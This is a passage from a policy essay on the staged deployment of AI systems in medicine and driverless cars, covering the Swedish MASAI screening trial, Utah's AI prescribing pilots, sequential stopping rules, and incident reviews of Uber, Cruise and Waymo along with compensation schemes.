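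Parallel running tests premises 2 and 3 without exposing anyone to the AI's errors, but in most fields it takes longer than in weather forecasting to find out whether a prediction was right. A hospital that silently runs a cancer-detection program may wait years to learn which patients had the disease.

### When a person signs off

The next step is to let the system advise the person who makes the decision. In principle this protects premise 4, because the person can catch a harmful answer before it affects anyone. The amount of protection depends on how much of the work the person does.

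Suppose a program gets 5% of prescriptions wrong. A physician who catches four out of five errors lets through wrong prescriptions in 1% of cases. If months of correct answers have made the physician careless, and they catch only one error in ten, that rises to 4.5%. The physician signs in both cases, so the signature doesn't show how carefully they checked.

Physicians also need enough time to check each prescription. If a company handles 10,000 prescriptions a month and each takes three minutes to check, it needs 500 hours of physicians' time, or about three full-time physicians. If use doubles and the company hires nobody, each check has to take half as long. Waymo's remote staff had a similar problem during the San Francisco blackout.

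Sign-off is therefore most useful when the reviewer can do the job at least as well as the program, can see evidence other than the program's answer, and has time to disagree. The community health workers in the Nigerian study, for example, could hardly tell which of the model's suggestions to follow. Sign-off also has to come early enough to prevent harm. A review a week later can stop a patient from using an unsuitable skin cream, but it may come too late for a patient who has taken the wrong dose of an anti-clotting drug.

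A regulator can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons among the real X-ray scans. A company could mix a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the physicians' queue, block them from reaching a pharmacy, and report how many the physicians caught. Without a test like this, if physicians rarely disagree with the program, it could mean either that the program is good or that nobody is checking.

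### Randomized introduction in Swedish breast screening

A health system can also introduce AI for a randomly chosen half of its patients and detect harm by comparing the two halves. Sweden did this on a large scale in the MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

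Normally two radiologists read each woman's breast X-ray. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations that scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. A radiologist still read every examination, but most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and the trial could measure how this affected them.

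The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. These include cancers that the screening missed, so the number should be higher if a system misses more cancers.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
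| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates in the first row work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AusDoc headline presents this as a 12% cut, but chance could easily produce such a difference, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. So the trial shows that AI did not make this harm much worse, but it does not show that AI reduced it.

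Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening in the AI group also found 29% more cancers and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have caught some of the other 65 or so, and finding those earlier is a gain if earlier treatment helps. Others may never have harmed the woman, in which case treatment was unnecessary. Two years is too short to tell how many were of each kind.

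The researchers think the results could justify using AI in screening, especially where radiologists are scarce, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. That seems fair for programs in which at least one radiologist reads every examination, but the trial did not test AI reading alone.

MASAI is good evidence for premises 2 and 4 together. It compared the system with existing practice and would have revealed a large increase in a harm that is slow to appear. But the final results came out more than three years after the last woman joined. A health system that wants to act sooner can expand use of the system based on early measures, such as detection and false alarms, and keep the randomized groups until the interval cancers are known.

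### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has let AI systems issue prescriptions, with oversight that loosens in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and an industry's regulator can agree to adjust a rule for one product for a limited, supervised period, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments under such an agreement in October 2026. An adult pays $4.99 a month, answers questions and scans their face with a phone, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

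According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious harm to any patient and written approval from the state.

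Two other companies, Doctronic and Legion, have similar agreements to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic's began in January 2026, and its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Legion's system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or mania. The last two rows use the 3/n rule to show how high the rate of serious harm could still be if none had been observed.

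| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each case first | 100 patients | 250 patients | 250 requests |
| Physician reviews each case afterwards | up to the 500th patient | next 1,000 patients | next 1,000 requests |
| Later checks | 10% a month | 5–10% a month | random monthly sample |
| Agreement required | 95% | no figure in the draft | over 98%, then over 99% |
| Harm still possible after the first stage | 3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
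| Harm still possible after the second stage | 0.6% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

(KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes Nolla's second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would lower 0.6% to 0.5%.)

These limits are loose. If Nolla's first 100 patients come to no harm, as many as 12 of the next 400 could still suffer serious harm at a rate the first stage did not exclude. If the second stage also passes without serious harm and 10,000 people then use the app, as many as 60 of them could be seriously harmed. This is less alarming for creams and gels, because they rarely injure anyone and a patient can stop using them. The low stakes make acne a sensible place to start, but premise 1 also applies less strongly to acne than to strokes or road deaths.

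Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. Even if the AI got every one right, that would be weak evidence that it can handle people who photograph themselves in bad light or forget to mention another medicine. The first 100 patients are a useful test mainly because they are real users. But the stages may last only four and eight weeks, and harms that take longer to develop will not show up in that time.

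The 95% target is also easier to reach than it looks. If physicians would agree with a program only 92% of the time, it still has an 18% chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100. And physicians who see the AI's prescription first may approve one they would not have written. Nolla could avoid this by having physicians write their own prescriptions for the first 100 patients before seeing the AI's.

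The third stage is close to a full release with reporting duties. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous and the AI writes 10,000 prescriptions. Physicians who check a random tenth of them have a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten dangerous ones, and on average they miss nine. Nolla's rule that a physician reviews every side effect helps if patients notice the side effect and report it.

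### The dispute over prescription renewals

Whether renewing a prescription is safer than starting one depends on the drug. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) reports that Doctronic's system covers almost 200 drugs, including antidepressants and drugs that prevent clotting. The first stage has 250 patients, or little more than one per drug on average, and the first two stages together have 1,250, or about six per drug. Common drugs will have more, and some drugs may have none. A clean record that comes mostly from cholesterol pills would be poor evidence about a drug that prevents clotting. A safer design would set the stages separately for each class of drug, with the riskiest last.

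In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also complained about how late it had learned of the agreement. The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It also invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

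That answered the worry about immediate danger, but not the board's main concern, which was whether the AI should later renew prescriptions without a physician's approval. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that renewals often need individual judgment, for instance about overdue laboratory tests, new side effects or interactions with a recently added drug. Doctronic's system is supposed to ask about all of these. The pilot should show whether it does so well enough, given that patients may not know the answers.

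The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months after the launch. Doctronic rated disagreements between its system and the physicians as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measures of it for the later stages.

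That order is understandable, since safety comes first, but it means oversight could loosen before anyone knows whether the system helps. Doctronic proposed the pilot because patients go without medicine when renewals are slow. To check whether the pilot reduces these gaps in treatment, the state would have to compare Doctronic's users with similar patients who renew in the usual way. Measuring the AI's agreement with physicians can't replace this comparison, because the AI could match them perfectly and repeat their mistakes. Doctronic notes in its proposal that physicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

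Utah can waive only its own rules. Researchers have asked whether the system needs federal review as a medical device, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. The state has continued to add pilots. It announced three in October: Nolla's, another for refills, and one for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

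### Approval before the evidence is complete

Under conditional approval, a regulator lets people use a product while the company gathers the required evidence, and withdraws approval if the results are bad. The FDA, which has the longest experience with this, created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can win approval by showing an effect that probably predicts a benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

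Accelerated approval brought effective drugs for HIV and leukemia to patients sooner, but many confirmatory trials have been late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992, 104 of which still had unfinished trials. Of those, 35 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20 of them.

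Withdrawal can be slow even after a trial fails. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial found in 2019 that it did not work, and the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020. The company resisted, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In late 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and gave it a faster withdrawal procedure.

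NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to use, began early value assessments in 2022 for devices and software that might meet an urgent need. If a product looks promising, NICE recommends its use for a fixed period and lists the evidence that the company must collect. In January 2025 it recommended four AI tools that help clinicians spot broken bones on X-rays. In 2023, however, it decided that software for finding suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays needed more research first, even though missed diagnoses do serious harm.

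Companies must confirm to NICE each year that they are collecting the evidence, and NICE can withdraw its recommendation if they are not. Withdrawal would not affect a company's legal right to sell the product, but it would hurt a company that wants hospitals to buy it.

In December 2025, the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital health devices. It accepts up to about ten companies in each of four areas, including behavioral health. The agency may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including approval before sale, while the companies collect and report data from real use. The devices are for patients in a Medicare program that ties part of its payment to patients' improvement.

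Payment by results gives companies a strong reason to measure outcomes, but a patient's improvement does not by itself show that the device worked. Many depressed patients improve without treatment, as those on Therabot's waiting list did, so a payment formula that compares patients only with their own starting scores would credit a useless app with that improvement. Medicare could correct for this by subtracting the improvement of similar patients who did not use the device. TEMPO is too recent to show whether the FDA would remove a device that performed badly.

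### Conditions that regulators can enforce

Regulators have had the most success with conditions that a company must meet before it gets something it wants. Doctronic could not drop advance approval by physicians until the state was satisfied, and three months after launch it was still in its first stage. A company that owes the FDA a confirmatory trial already has approval and sales, so it gains little by hurrying. By then the FDA's main threat is to withdraw a drug that some patients want to keep. The 2022 law makes part of the company's commitment to run the trial a condition of approval.

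Expiry dates work in a similar way. An accelerated approval continues until the FDA ends it, whereas Nolla's permission lasts 12 months from its launch unless the state extends it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). If the evidence is late, Utah can let the permission lapse. But the medical board's failure to stop the renewal pilot shows that only the state itself can use these powers, and officials who have championed a program may be reluctant to use them.

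A regulator can easily check limits on the number of users if it can see prescriptions or vehicle registrations. Attentive review by physicians is much harder to enforce, because a physician can sign a file without reading it. To detect this, the regulator needs to do something like plant errors in the files and see whether physicians catch them.

Doctronic's draft agreement requires it to report any harmful outcome of which it "becomes aware", so it may have nothing to report if it never contacts its patients. The researchers in Nairobi phoned patients after their visits. Utah could require Doctronic and Nolla to phone a random tenth of their patients three months after each prescription, and could easily check whether they had made the calls.

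## Monitoring, stopping rules and compensation

Phone calls to patients give a regulator a list of injuries. To judge whether a system does more harm than existing practice, the regulator also needs to know how many people used the system and how often similar people are harmed without it. Someone also needs the power to stop its use, and someone has to pay the people it has already injured.

### What to count

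American rules require companies with driverless cars to tell NHTSA about crashes, but not how many miles the cars drove or whether a person was driving. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo but for no other company. Cruise's cars had 50 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and Zoox's had 10. If Zoox's cars had driven 10 million miles, their crash rate would be about a quarter of the rate for human drivers in the four cities IIHS studied, but if they had driven 1 million, it would be about two and a half times the human rate. David Harkey, who heads IIHS, said that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

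The reporting rules can also change. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes until 2025, when an amendment raised the minimum damage that must be reported. A drop in reports after the amendment would not show that the cars had become safer.

The FDA requires medical device makers to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but these reports don't include how many patients used the product without harm. The requirement doesn't apply to a general chatbot unless the FDA treats it as a device.

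Even a complete crash rate leaves out some harms. Drawing on their experience leading safety work at Lyft, Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a driver also protects passengers, and that companies have removed the driver without replacing this protection. They report that in Waymo's first nine months in Austin, the company called 911 about 99 times for passengers who had passed out or couldn't get out of the car. One Waymo car held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer got in and moved the car. A passenger who feels threatened by someone outside may be stuck in a car that has stopped to wait for support.

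Like crashes, these harms have to be measured against the amount of travel and compared with the rate in cars with human drivers. The 99 calls are hard to interpret without the number of trips, and passengers also pass out in ordinary taxis, where the driver may or may not call for help. Removing the driver also removes the risk that the driver will attack the passenger, and Yarin and Anand acknowledge that many women feel safer without a stranger at the wheel. Nobody publishes a fair comparison, which would count assaults, medical emergencies and trapped passengers per million trips, with and without a driver.

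Regulators have begun to address problems with driverless cars other than crashes. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that in July 2026 NHTSA warned companies about a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, and that it is preparing the first federal performance standards for such cars. Tsipursky wants the standards to cover unusual situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and to limit what remote staff may tell a car to do. Companies would also have to log those instructions, which would help investigators tell whether the software or a person had made a mistake.

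### A stopping rule worked through

A stopping rule specifies in advance what evidence of harm will end or suspend a system's use. Without one, people who want to keep the system can respond to each injury by asking for more data.

Suppose a hospital introduces a program that suggests drug doses. The hospital would accept 1 serious injury per 1,000 patients and considers 3 per 1,000 harmful. It is willing to take a 5% chance of stopping an acceptable program and a 10% chance of clearing a harmful one. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, turns such choices into a stopping rule.

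After each patient, the hospital calculates how much likelier the record so far would be at the harmful rate than at the acceptable one. With k injuries among n patients, this ratio is

(0.003/0.001)^k × (0.997/0.999)^(n − k).

Each injury multiplies the ratio by 3, and each patient who escapes injury multiplies it by about 0.998. The hospital stops using the program if the ratio reaches

(1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18,

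and clears it if the ratio falls to

0.10/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.105.

The hospital continues until then. Three injuries raise the ratio to 27, but about 200 uninjured patients bring it back down to 18. So the hospital stops if three injuries occur among the first 205 patients.

| Serious injuries so far | Stop if the latest occurs by patient | Clear if there are no more by patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,124 |
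| 1 | – | 1,673 |
| 2 | – | 2,222 |
| 3 | 205 | 2,772 |
| 4 | 754 | 3,321 |
| 5 | 1,303 | 3,870 |

Whether the program is harmful or acceptable, the hospital needs a little over 2,000 patients on average to reach a decision. A test with a fixed number of patients and the same error rates would need about 3,900. But if the program is harmful, an average of six or seven patients will suffer serious injuries before the hospital decides. The hospital could stop a harmful program sooner by accepting a higher chance of stopping an acceptable one.

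A program can pass the test and still exceed the acceptable injury rate. After 1,124 patients without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7 per 1,000 under the 3/n rule. A program that injures 1.8 patients per 1,000, nearly twice the acceptable rate, would have roughly a 60% chance of passing. The hospital should treat a pass as permission for the next stage of release and keep counting injuries. It should also restart the test after a major software update.

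Injuries that take time to appear weaken the rule. Suppose the hospital treats 300 patients a month and learns of injuries three months after treatment. By the time it hears of the third injury, it will have exposed about 900 more patients. It could reduce that number by treating fewer patients until the first results are in.

### Why repeated looks mislead

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data, at the end of the study. With the usual 5% threshold, researchers then have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they instead look five times as the data build up, and stop at the first "significant" result, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and with 20 about 25%. The risk rises because a random fluctuation could cross the threshold at any look, and researchers who stop when one does can't see whether it would have faded with more data.

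A company that wants good news can make the same mistake by checking every month whether its system is significantly safer than existing practice and announcing the first positive result. That result is weaker evidence than it appears.

Wald's test lets the hospital check the results after every patient. The hospital stops only if the record so far is at least 18 times more likely with a program at the harmful rate than with one at the acceptable rate. A program at the harmful rate produces such a record about 90% of the time, so one at the acceptable rate can do so at most about 5% of the time (90%/18), however often the hospital checks.

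### Single events that should stop use

Because the test compares only two rates, following it can mean continuing when any sensible hospital would stop. If two of the first ten patients suffered serious injuries, the ratio would be just under 9, and the hospital would carry on. Yet at the acceptable rate, the chance of exactly two injuries in ten patients is about 1 in 22,000.

The stopping rules should also list events that require suspending use regardless of how many harms have been counted. One is a serious failure whose cause is likely to recur. If a dosing program confuses milligrams with micrograms, the hospital doesn't need to estimate how often this happens before switching the program off. The list should also include the failure of a safeguard, such as an alert that never appears on the screen, even if nobody gets hurt. Evidence that a company has hidden something should also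 require suspension, because the regulator can then no longer trust the count.

Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) argues that regulators should judge driverless cars by consistent data from millions of miles, and not overreact to one incident or viral video. One crash is indeed almost no evidence of how often a fleet crashes. But investigators can find out why it happened, and if the cause is in software that every car uses, the crash is evidence about the whole fleet.

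Suspending a system also does harm if the system is safer than existing practice. By Waymo's own figures, taking all its cars off the road for a week would lead to about 0.8 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. A regulator can often reduce that harm by suspending use only in one city, at certain times of day, or for one kind of patient. It can also freeze the size of a fleet while it investigates, so that existing passengers keep their service.

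### Uber's test car

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, set out its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

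The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but did not brake hard because Uber had designed it to leave such emergencies to the operator. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's emergency braking while the Uber software was driving. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

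The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had done too little about this. It rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera facing the operator, and it had removed the second operator from its test cars. The woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight also contributed.

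Uber had data that could show when an operator was not watching the road, but hardly anyone looked at it. The "human monitor" that the Minneapolis ordinance would have required could go unchecked in the same way. After the crash, Uber put the second operator back, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and kept Volvo's emergency braking available while its software was driving.

The NTSB recommended that Arizona let companies test only after they explained how they would manage inattentive operators. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, and 20 months after the crash it found that Arizona had not acted. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

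### What Cruise left out

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what Cruise told NHTSA.

On a video call the next morning, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical trouble stopped that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the rules required it to describe what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but another report ten days after the crash still left out the dragging.

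California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The department can suspend a company's permits immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). CBS News reported that the department gave several grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver aboard.

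A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded that employees had not intentionally misled regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise complied with the terms.

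Cruise also paid a $1.5 million penalty under an agreement with NHTSA. These sums were tiny for a company in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion, so losing its permits was a much stronger penalty. The agreement also required Cruise to report its mileage, how many cars it was running, whether they had drivers, and the traffic violations it observed. IIHS needed much of the same information from all the companies.

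### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature makes the cars move if they are blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the software then wrongly identified some cars as blocking the school bus.

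Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22, about a week after the new software had reached most of the fleet. Its engineers found the cause in October, a company committee decided on October 30 to fix it without waiting for the next regular update, and every affected car had the fix by November 17. In those eight weeks the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles, based on the 2 million a week that NHTSA reported at the time. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so the defect would not have shown up in a crash rate.

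Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by late November and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In December Waymo announced a recall covering the fix it had already installed, but declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Texas law prevents cities from regulating driverless cars, so the district could not force Waymo to stop.

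A pause at those hours would have done little harm. If it had removed 1% of the fleet's miles for eight weeks, Waymo's own figures imply about 0.03 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Meanwhile, the cars were passing buses when children might be crossing, because of a problem that Waymo had only recently fixed.

The violations continued after the recall. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent remote staff a question about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. The update had removed one cause of the violations, but mistakes by remote staff could still lead to them.

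Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus. Many people break this law, and Waymo considered how often when it decided on the recall. Comparing its cars with human drivers helps show how much danger Waymo's cars added, but it doesn't excuse leaving a defect unrepaired when the company can fix it.

In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, and police don't see every violation. The useful measure of exposure would be how many times the cars met a stopped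 school bus. Waymo could probably calculate this from its recordings, and NHTSA could ask for it.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a line of traffic and run across the street in front of the Waymo. The Waymo was traveling at 17 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It braked but could not avoid her. She reported minor injuries, and a remote agent called 911.

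NHTSA opened an investigation five days later based on this one event. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asks whether the car took appropriate care, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour when it hit the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

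Even if that is right, the comparison covers only braking. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at that hour, and so might not have hit her at all. Unlike the school bus violations, this event does not point to an obvious defect, so it justified an investigation but not suspending the whole fleet.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The company reportedly plans to expand its fleet to 20,000. At that size, a defect that takes eight weeks to find and fix would affect about five times as many cars, unless Waymo tries each update on a small part of the fleet first.

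### Who should decide

Waymo's own committees decided on the fix and the recall. A company can often act fastest because it receives the data first and can update every car. But it also loses revenue when it stops, and Waymo declined to stop in Austin. NHTSA can require a company to repair a defect, but it does not license driverless cars, so it cannot suspend a company's license. California's power to suspend permits immediately is better suited to early deployment.

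In drug trials, an independent committee reviews the results during the trial and advises whether to stop, and the company doesn't see the comparison until the end. A city or hospital could similarly have an outside body receive the data directly and apply the stopping rule. The body would need the authority to suspend use, or at least to publish its advice. The rule should set out in advance what evidence allows a restart, or officials may hesitate to suspend a useful system for fear of never getting it back.

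An outside body can't apply a rule to events it never hears about. Cruise's case suggests that regulators should ask for raw video and logs as well as a written account, since NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video. Staff also need to be able to report mistakes safely. American pilots can report their own unintentional errors to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize them for those errors. A similar system could encourage remote agents to admit giving a car the wrong answer, or clinicians to admit following bad advice.

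### Who should pay

Someone injured by an ordinary driver can sue for negligence, but someone injured by software usually has to show that the product was defective or the company was careless, which can require expensive experts and access to company records. If early deployment exposes people to risks that nobody could have found in testing, some victims will be unable to prove that anyone was at fault. This weakens premise 5, because others will learn from these victims' injuries while the victims themselves may receive no compensation.

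Under a 2018 British law, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to sue a software company. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they can cover $5 million in damages, which also protects victims if a small company goes bankrupt.

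Compulsory insurance could also deter companies that are too optimistic about harm. In the earlier example, a tax charged after harm occurred did not deter a company that expected $4 of harm per user, although the regulator expected $12. An insurer that agreed with the regulator would charge at least $12 per user in advance, more than the $10 each user pays, so the company would not release the system. This works only if the insurer has enough data to estimate the harm, which gives the company another reason to share its exposure figures.

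In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the American market and threatened supplies. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault compensation program, which pays people injured by routine vaccines without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. If an injury is on an official list and appears within a set time, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. People must apply to the program before they can sue the manufacturer. A tax on vaccines funds the program, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

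A similar fund would suit driverless cars, because it is usually clear whether a car hit someone. It would also be affordable. If Waymo's cars have been in crashes that killed two people over 271 million miles, paying $10 million for each death, whoever was at fault, would have cost about 7 cents a mile. Such a fund would be harder to run in medicine. The invented stroke program misses 120 strokes in every 1,000, but a doctor would have missed some of those too, and nobody can tell which. New Zealand avoids much of this difficulty by compensating people injured by medical treatment, whether or not anyone was at fault, and in return it largely prevents them from suing.

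The design of such a fund determines whether it helps anyone. A separate American program covers emergency products such as COVID-19 vaccines. By mid-2025, it had received more than 13,000 claims about COVID-19 products and paid only a few dozen. A flat charge, like the vaccine tax, gives a company no reason to be safer than its competitors. A fund for AI systems should charge each company according to its own safety record, once its systems have been used enough to measure that record.

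### Whether heavy duties deter useful systems

The main objection to these measures is that they could keep good systems out of use. The vaccine makers that left the market sold products that saved many lives. A company pays for the harm it causes but receives only part of the value of the harm it prevents. If driverless taxis kill three people in a city and save ten, the company might owe $30 million for the three deaths, but nobody pays it directly for the ten lives saved. Institutions that keep to existing practice often face no comparable charge. A hospital that refuses a good stroke program rarely has to pay the patients whose strokes the program would have caught.

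Compensation can add several times the cost of a cheap tool. Penda's model costs about 4 cents per patient. If a tool like it seriously injured one patient in 100,000, and each received $20,000, the compensation fund would need another 20 cents per patient, five times the cost of the model. That might still be worth paying, but a clinic with no money to spare could drop the tool and leave its patients worse off.

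This is a good reason to limit how much companies pay and to share some of the cost. Where a system serves people who would otherwise get no care, a government or donor could pay into the fund, because the public benefits from what early use reveals. Companies' duties can also vary with the risk. For example, an acne app doesn't need the same insurance as a program that prescribes drugs to prevent clotting.

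But the objection applies much less to reporting and stopping rules than to compensation. When Congress protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits, it still required injuries to be reported and made sure that victims could be paid. Counting miles or patients takes little extra work for a company that already records them. A duty to report those counts would mainly threaten companies whose systems have high rates of harm.
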